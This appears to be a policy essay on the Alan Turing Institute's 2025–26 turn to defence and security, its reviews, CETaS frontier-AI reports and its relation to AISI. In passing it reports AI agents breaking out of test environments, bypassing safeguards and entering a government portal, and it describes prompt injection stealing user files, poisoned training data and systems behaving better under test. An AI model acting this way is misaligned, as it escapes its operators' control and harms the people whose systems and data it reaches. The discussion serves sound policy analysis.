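In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to the Guardian, they alleged that the trustees had failed to give the Institute direction or hold its leaders to account, that its internal culture was toxic, and that it could collapse if Kyle withdrew its funding. They also said the trustees had not acted on the letter of no confidence.

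The annual accounts allow a partial test of the claim about collapse. Two years of deficits had reduced the Institute's total funds from £46.3 million to £28.3 million by March 2025, a rate of loss it could not have sustained for long. But the trustees attributed the latest deficit to starting new projects while the old ones were still running, and £11.1 million of the remaining money was uncommitted, above the trustees' own minimum of £9.2 million. In December 2025 the auditors reported no material doubt that the Institute could carry on for at least another year.

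The Institute was not about to run out of money while it kept the government's grant. The whistleblowers had said the danger was losing that grant, and they were right, since £11.1 million would have replaced the core grant for about seven months. The accounts don't show whether the charge about culture was true. Gurr told the BBC later that year that an outside investigation had found no substance in the allegations.

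The Institute replied to Kyle on 15 August. Its public position was acceptance, and Gurr wrote in the annual report that the Institute was proud to play its part at a time of national need. The board asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the Institute could support the government's ambitions for AI in defence, national security and intelligence.

Innes resigned on 27 August, and the news became public the following week. In a statement reported by Computer Weekly, she said that her reorganisation of the Institute was coming to an end and that it was the right time for new leadership. The timing suggests other reasons as well, because she had lost the confidence of many of her staff and a minister had just questioned whether executives like her were suitable. Staff thought she was cutting too much, or cutting badly, while the government thought she had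 not gone far enough.

Ministers were still dissatisfied after she left. In a written answer of 18 September, Lord Vallance, a science minister and former government chief scientific adviser, said that the Institute had made progress but needed to move further away from "a broad portfolio of projects" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). By then the Institute had decided to end or hand over 78 of its projects.

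### A new chair and a second review

In March 2026 the Charity Commission responded to the complaint by giving the trustees formal advice that reminded them of their legal duties. This is milder than an official warning or a statutory inquiry, which the regulator can also use. The advice supported the whistleblowers to some extent on governance, but they had asked for more. Gurr resigned as chair on 1 April, according to AcademicJobs, a university recruitment site.

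UKRI published its midterm review the next day, according to the date in the web address of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the reviewers saw "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged that strategic alignment with national priorities and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

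They made five recommendations. The Institute should:

- have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core;
- set its priorities more openly and strengthen its governance;
- bring back outside scientific advice and scrutiny;
- work more closely with the organisations that matter most to it, and give them seats on its board;
- agree with EPSRC on a way of measuring value for money.

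The first of these reversed the position of EPSRC's 2023 panel, which had endorsed the three grand challenges and thought that a national institute should bring together experts from across British AI. UKRI now wanted the Institute to have one mission. It was still interested in responsible AI, one of the six priorities in the AI strategy it had published in February, but it apparently expected other organisations to do the work.

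The advice to "reinstate" outside scientists suggests that the Institute had lost some of its independent advice, a change that had attracted little notice. In 2023 the panel interviewed members of three advisory groups, on science and innovation, on skills, and on the Institute's relations with other bodies. In the 2024–25 annual report the trustees described one, a board of strategic partners. The Institute's partners include the Ministry of Defence, GCHQ, Accenture, Roche and the Met Office. These organisations know what they need, but it isn't their job to warn the Institute that a new technology is about to overtake its plans. The Institute had suffered badly from missing one such technology, and its reorganisation seems to have left it with fewer people placed to spot the next.

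Replacing Gurr and Innes did not change the direction. UKRI gave the incoming chief executive until September 2026 to produce a plan and measures for judging its success, and promised an independent assessment. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* also reported that Charlotte Deane thought the Institute had real value and potential. She also warned of "difficult changes" where the national interest required them.

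A more favourable verdict came on 30 November, when Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the Institute was on the right trajectory after a turbulent period. This appears to be the assessment that UKRI had promised. It came about two months after the deadline for the plan, which was long enough to judge whether the plan was sensible and whether managers had started on it, but too soon to know whether the Institute would produce better research or make the country any safer.

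### Was the redirection right?

The best argument for the redirection is that security was the area where the Institute could do work that others could not. Few universities can handle secret data or employ a large team with security clearance, and the government may not want to depend on foreign companies for such work. The 2023 panel cited the Institute's security policy centre, CETaS, as an example of work that would have been hard to do elsewhere. Even hostile critics such as Alex Chalmers had made an exception for the defence programme.

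The Institute's customers also seemed to favour defence work. Income from the defence and security subsidiary was £14.4 million in the year to March 2025, while income from other research partners fell from £11.4 million to £9.5 million. Ministers could also say that several organisations already studied the ethics of AI, and that the panel had warned the Institute against duplicating other people's work.

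Wendy Hall made the most direct case against the focus on defence and security. She told the Guardian that it would make the institute too narrow to remain a national institute for AI, and that if the government wanted a defence institute it should call it one. The 2023 panel's description of a national institute supports her. The panel wrote that such an institute should convene the best people from the whole field and represent Britain to researchers around the world, both of which will be harder for a body that does much of its work in secret.

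Hall objects partly to the name, and the government could have met that objection by founding a separate defence institute and leaving the national one alone. That would have cost more, and ministers would have had to explain the national institute's purpose, which nobody had done to general satisfaction since 2015. Her broader point is harder to answer, because Britain now has AISI for the most capable models and an institute for security, but no national body whose main job is to study how ordinary AI systems affect the people who live with them.

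The Institute's history suggests another objection more strongly than any of its defenders did. Before 2022 it followed the wishes of its university partners and commercial customers, none of whom was asking about language models. It will now follow the wishes of defence and security officials, who are better informed about threats but will also pay for answers to the questions they already have. The remedy would be to reserve some of the core grant for research that no customer has requested. Outside scientists, whose involvement UKRI recommended, would help choose it.

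Hardly anyone in this dispute asked for more research on frontier-AI safety. The staff who signed the letters were concerned about their leaders, and Hall was concerned about breadth. Kyle wanted the Institute to focus on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and the Centre for British Progress wanted something similar. UKRI's five recommendations do not mention frontier-AI safety. Most of those involved probably assumed that AISI was handling the subject, but that was a weak reason to have no view on whether the national institute for AI should contribute.

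Events soon made the gap more noticeable. OpenAI's agents misbehaved most often in May and June 2026, just after UKRI had told the Institute to write its new plan. The fellows of the Royal Society sent their letter in the month the plan was due. In October George Williamson, the new chief executive, gave an interview about a different danger, that foreign suppliers might switch off the AI Britain depended on (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

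The new mission leaves some room for frontier-AI safety. A model that helps criminals attack a power station is clearly a security problem, and "national resilience" could easily include a hospital or water company that relies on a model and cannot cope when it fails. Loss of human control fits less well, because a defence customer will usually want to know what an enemy might do with an AI system, and only sometimes what the system might do without hostile instructions.

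## Security research and language models at the Institute since 2025

In April 2026, UKRI told the Alan Turing Institute to put defence and security work, which it had already done for years, at the core of its mission. The Institute has since started recruiting people to build language models, the technology critics accused it of missing.

### The defence programme and CETaS

The Institute's defence and security programme applies data science and AI to defence, national security and cyber security, according to a profile of its deputy director, George Balston, by the defence think tank RUSI. The Institute runs the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre (DARe) with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. CETaS, its policy centre, writes reports on how new technology affects security.

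Even Alex Chalmers, in the essay that Muffett reposted, spared the Institute's security side from criticism. It had its own team, relied less on borrowed professors, and had customers who could take their money elsewhere. Outsiders can read what CETaS publishes but cannot inspect work done on secret data, so the programme's reputation depends heavily on people who have seen the results or paid for them.

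Christian de Vartavan, who runs a blockchain consultancy, disagreed with the Institute's turn to defence in an article for Lib Dem Voice, *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*. He thought the government should have founded a dedicated defence institute, because defence work needs security clearance and special infrastructure that a converted civil institute lacks. He also listed the bodies already in the field, including the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which brings AI into military operations, and a defence innovation organisation with a large protected budget.

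DARe is on the same list, which weakens the claim that the Institute is ill-equipped, but the list still raises the question of what the Institute can add. A reader replied that putting a new group inside an existing organisation is quicker and less risky than founding an institute, and that managers can quietly remove the group if it fails. This is a good argument for the programme as it was before 2025, when it was one part of a larger institute, but a weak one for reorganising everything else around it.

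### Two CETaS reports on frontier AI

CETaS has worked on frontier AI since at least 2023, when it and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote a guide for policymakers on how the British government should understand and respond to the risks of AI. The two organisations looked for points in the life of an AI system, from development to use, at which the government could act. According to Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a summary of the guide, they grouped their proposals under the aims of seeing and understanding what is happening, promoting good practice, and giving developers incentives to follow it. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would serve the first aim, and a fine for hiding one would serve the last.

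David Leslie's 2019 guide for civil servants also covered a project from start to finish, but it was for the team that owned the system. The CETaS guide was for a government that mostly does not own the systems it worries about and may not know what their developers are doing. Governments are usually in that position with frontier models, so the guide is much closer to frontier-AI safety than anything the Institute published before ChatGPT.

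The most recent CETaS report on the subject came out on 30 April 2026. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, it examines what will drive the next advances in frontier AI if larger models alone do not, and what Britain should do about it. The researchers identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and types of hardware, and assessed how each might overcome AI's present limits in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality.

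They concluded that gains would probably come from combining these approaches rather than from a single breakthrough. The most promising areas were tool use, the design of the system around a model, and post-training, in which developers adjust a model after its main training, for example by rewarding good answers. Access to large amounts of computing power would still separate the leading countries from the rest. Newer methods might look worse than they are for a while, because engineers have spent years refining the existing ones. The researchers also expected AI to automate more of AI research, letting laboratories pursue many more ideas at once.

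CETaS recommended that the government should:

- monitor new approaches and set up a permanent group, drawn from several disciplines, to assess AI for national security;
- train more people, both in building large models and in narrower specialisms;
- pay for shared facilities, including hardware for trials and secure sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing advanced systems;
- speed up the use of AI in valuable industries and make it easier for public bodies to adopt.

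It also asked for more secure ways for the government, the leading AI companies and trusted partners to share information.

The forecast is hard to prove wrong, since nearly any breakthrough will combine something new with something old. It also resembles the AI Council's hope in 2021 that Britain could leapfrog existing methods, although CETaS was careful not to suggest that Britain could do without computing power. The proposal for a permanent assessment group is more valuable. Nobody in the British system had the job of watching language models between 2019 and 2022, and a group to do it would have cost little.

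Ardi Janjeva, a senior researcher at CETaS, said that a country that waits for the effects of a new kind of AI loses the ability to shape them. Frontier-AI safety researchers reason in much the same way about loss of control. But Janjeva was concerned with economic power and strategic advantage, and the proposals follow from that concern. Faster adoption would help Britain compete, but it would also put more systems into use before anyone knew how they fail. CETaS treated the automation of AI research mainly as a reason the competition might speed up, while safety researchers see it as a danger in itself, because people may be unable to check work that machines produce so quickly.

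The sandboxes are the clearest overlap. Officials want them secured against spies, but recent cases have shown that they must also contain AI systems. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), AI agents have broken out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards.

### Protecting a country and controlling a machine

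A country can use AI for its own defence and can defend itself against attackers who use AI. Keeping an AI system under its operators' control is a different task, because the system may do harm even when nobody intends any. In a paper on AI and national security, the American think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes hostile interference with an AI system from misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The table applies this distinction to five cases.

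| Case | Is there a hostile person? | Does the system act against its user's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Military analysts use AI to find vehicles in satellite pictures | No | No |
| Criminals use a chatbot to plan an attack on a water company | Yes | No |
| An enemy plants bad training data, and a military model misidentifies certain aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| An agent reads hidden instructions on a web page and sends out its user's files | Yes | Yes |
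| An agent breaks into a government data portal to finish an ordinary task | No | Yes |

The work on satellite pictures and the water company is ordinary security research of a kind the Institute's defence customers would recognise. The work on planted data and hidden instructions belongs to both security and AI safety. CNAS points out that a model an enemy has tampered with may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools for detecting and limiting harm apply to both.

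The data portal is harder to classify. OpenAI's agent did something very similar to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. To the people who run such a portal, a break-in by a stray agent looks like any other, and the same alarms and passwords help against it. But investigators will not find an attacker, and the operator's remedy is to change how the agent was trained or what it is allowed to access. CNAS adds that misalignment can arise in ordinary training and may get worse as systems become more capable, so better defences against enemies will not eliminate it.

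A military commander who gives a task to an AI agent needs it to stop when told to, whether or not an enemy is involved. The Institute's new mission could therefore include research on controlling such agents if its defence customers asked for it.

Discussion of defence AI in Britain has so far been more about testing for reliability. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an article from the technology trade body techUK that cites CETaS research, argues that a defence ministry which cannot find out for itself how a system fails must trust the seller, and "that is not sovereignty". It recommends deliberately attacking the system, testing it on data unlike its training data, and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy. For instance, a model that reports 90% confidence in each of a hundred identifications should be right about 90 times.

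These methods would catch many of the failures described in Leslie's 2019 guide. They would work less well on a system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better during the test, a problem that particularly worries AI control researchers.

### Williamson and the June block

George Williamson became the Institute's chief executive in 2026. He had run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, the kind of background Peter Kyle had asked for the previous summer. On 10 October he set out his plans in an interview with Dan Milmo of the Guardian. Stan reports that the Institute would focus mainly on national resilience, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. The Institute had listed its work on detecting online harm for closure a year earlier, so it may have to rebuild some of the skills it needs to spot disinformation.

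Williamson's main warning was that Britain should not rely solely on "systems we can't inspect or control". The American government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026, and he said that political and commercial pressures could cut Britain off again. He said AI was already built into defence, national security, critical infrastructure and health care. He admitted that the Institute could not match the budgets of the large AI companies, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

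Others drew similar lessons. James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, said that American policy had turned a hypothetical concern into "a reality and a precedent", according to Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*. Nine days after Williamson's interview, Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that the prime minister's scientific advisers feared Britain would become merely a "high-value AI customer" if the government did not act urgently.

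*Locked in*, an article by the centre-left think tank IPPR, makes a more serious point for safety, that the American government, besides restricting access, had asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Early access to American models was a large part of what ministers had gained by setting up AISI. It had always depended on the companies' goodwill, but evidently the American government could withdraw it too.

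A small national model is only a partial answer to the June block. If an American supplier cut off a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, a modest British model could probably take over, because the task is not very demanding. But if a power company had to replace the best available model with a smaller one when checking its software for weaknesses, it would miss flaws that an attacker with better access could find. The block affected the most capable models, which Williamson does not propose to copy. His plan would protect everyday services much better than it would protect the country's ability to keep up with attackers.

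The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) agrees with Williamson that Britain should not try to match the American and Chinese companies, because of the scale and money involved. It proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI instead. Once users had downloaded an open model, nobody could cut them off from it or recall it if it proved dangerous. A nationally owned model under the Turing Institute's control would be easier to correct, but British firms would depend on the Turing Institute's permission.

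Williamson also told the Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages people in the industry give for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is also doubtful, but he sounded more worried about the systems themselves. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), he said that warnings from people inside the laboratories had to be taken seriously, though he thought the steps from present risks to an existential one were "quite significant and severe". He listed cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond what people have asked of them as his own concerns. He called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

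A person can reject every published percentage and still worry about the last item on Narayan's list. In Stan's account of the interview, Williamson does not address it, and Williamson's remark about systems that Britain cannot "control" concerned who owns and supplies them. Safety researchers mean something different by control. If British engineers train an agent to finish tasks above all else, it may treat barriers as obstacles to get around, as OpenAI's agents did. Ownership does help, because the owner can examine the model's inner workings and training data to diagnose problems, and can switch it off without asking anyone.

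### What the Institute is hiring people to do

On 25 September 2026, the Institute advertised for a Chief Technology Officer. In the advertisement, it describes its mission as securing Britain's "national resilience for the age of AI" and hopes to attract someone who has built AI systems at a frontier company or on a similar scale. Two of the 13 listed duties relate to testing. The new officer would lead the development of computing environments for training, evaluating and deploying models, and would set standards for engineering and technical assurance. Another duty is to build security, privacy and "responsible technology" into the Institute's products.

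The evaluation in this advertisement is part of engineering, because anyone who trains a model has to measure how well it works. The job would include that whether or not the Institute also looked for dangerous abilities.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, posted on 23 October, is more explicit about safety. In it, the Institute argues that reliance on foreign models limits Britain's ability "to scrutinise frontier systems at the level required for robust AI safety". It wants to be able to train, adapt and distil language models (distilling means training a small model to imitate a larger one). It links this work to evaluation and assurance, and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

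This is a notable change for an institute whose 2023 strategy mentioned large language models once. But most of the seven duties that follow would fall to any senior research leader: setting the agenda, building a team, raising money, forming partnerships, and applying the research to real problems, sometimes in secret settings. None is specifically about safety or evaluation. The scientist would oversee model development from data collection through medium-sized training runs to agentic systems and versions small enough for devices with little computing power.

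The plan does not quite fit the argument for it. A medium-sized British model would let researchers study every stage of training, which outsiders can almost never do with Claude or ChatGPT, and some of what they learned would apply to larger models. But to scrutinise the frontier systems that the Institute is worried about, they would still need access to those systems.

Agents are a more immediate concern. The Institute is recruiting a scientist to develop them, a few months after agents at two of the world's best-resourced AI companies exceeded their instructions. A team that builds agents for critical infrastructure will need people who know how agents get round restrictions, and the advertisement would be stronger if the duties included studying this. The successful candidate could still choose to study it, since the job includes setting the research agenda.

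The Institute offered a salary of £96,000 to £115,000, which is good pay for a British university researcher but far below what AI companies offer. So the Institute will have to rely on people who want to do public work, as AISI did.

### The division of work with AISI and the AI Taskforce

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest job of the public bodies that deal with frontier AI. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account of its results, it has tested the most capable models since November 2023 for abilities that matter to national security and public safety. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely, which AISI is to help write. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now appearing earlier, while companies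 are still developing their models. It also says that AISI staff want to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort, not impose requirements on developers.

The AI Taskforce is newer and easily confused with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became AISI. *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister, would lead it, and that it would borrow from the taskforce Britain set up during the Covid pandemic. In September 2025, Vallance had told Parliament that the Institute still had too many projects.

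The government has linked the AI Taskforce to AISI through Jade Leung, who helped to establish AISI and was its chief technology officer. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute has no comparable link. It was also not among the four public bodies behind the protective measures announced in October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Those bodies included AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyberattacks. The aim of the measures, protecting the country from AI risks, sounds very much like the mission the Institute had just adopted.

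The Institute and AISI seem to have published no agreement about who does what. They may well cooperate in private, since both work with the intelligence agencies and much of that work is secret. In public, the division is roughly that AISI examines frontier models built by others, while the Institute builds tools for defence and security customers, publishes policy research and plans to build its own models. This division would be sensible if it were deliberate, but it leaves out the AI that most people encounter. Bennett School (2025), a public policy centre at Cambridge, noted that nobody has the authority to audit the hundreds of AI systems already used in hospitals, welfare offices and councils, where access depends on the seller's consent. The Institute's ethics researchers used to advise public bodies on such systems, but the Institute has cut back that work.

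### Who would test a British model?

In June 2026, the British company Cosine announced a plan for a frontier model called Lumen Sovereign. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that BT, HSBC and the arms manufacturer BAE were among the companies that had signed up, and that Cosine would train the model on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. More such projects may follow, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a package to help British AI firms grow and to protect the country from threats.

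AISI is the obvious tester and could start immediately if Cosine invited it, but it tests by agreement. The Commons committee found that British law lacks, among other things, powers to demand access to a model, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop a dangerous system. These gaps apply to British and American developers alike. AISI might also see little reason to use scarce staff time on a model well behind the leading American models, even if a bank, a telephone network and an arms company were about to rely on it.

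The Institute could offer to do it, since it wants to provide "independent evaluation" and has staff who can work with secret information. But it also intends to build models. If it certified its own, it would be marking its own homework, as Hogarth had said of the AI companies. Rival developers might also object to handing their models to a competitor.

Without a new law, the government could make an AISI test a condition of training a model on a public supercomputer or with a public grant, and publish the results unless they would help an attacker. The Institute's own models should go through the same process. Models that anyone can download would have to be tested before release. Customers would still need to test models in their own setting, because AISI's tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks would not show whether a model leaves a patient's allergy out of a hospital summary.
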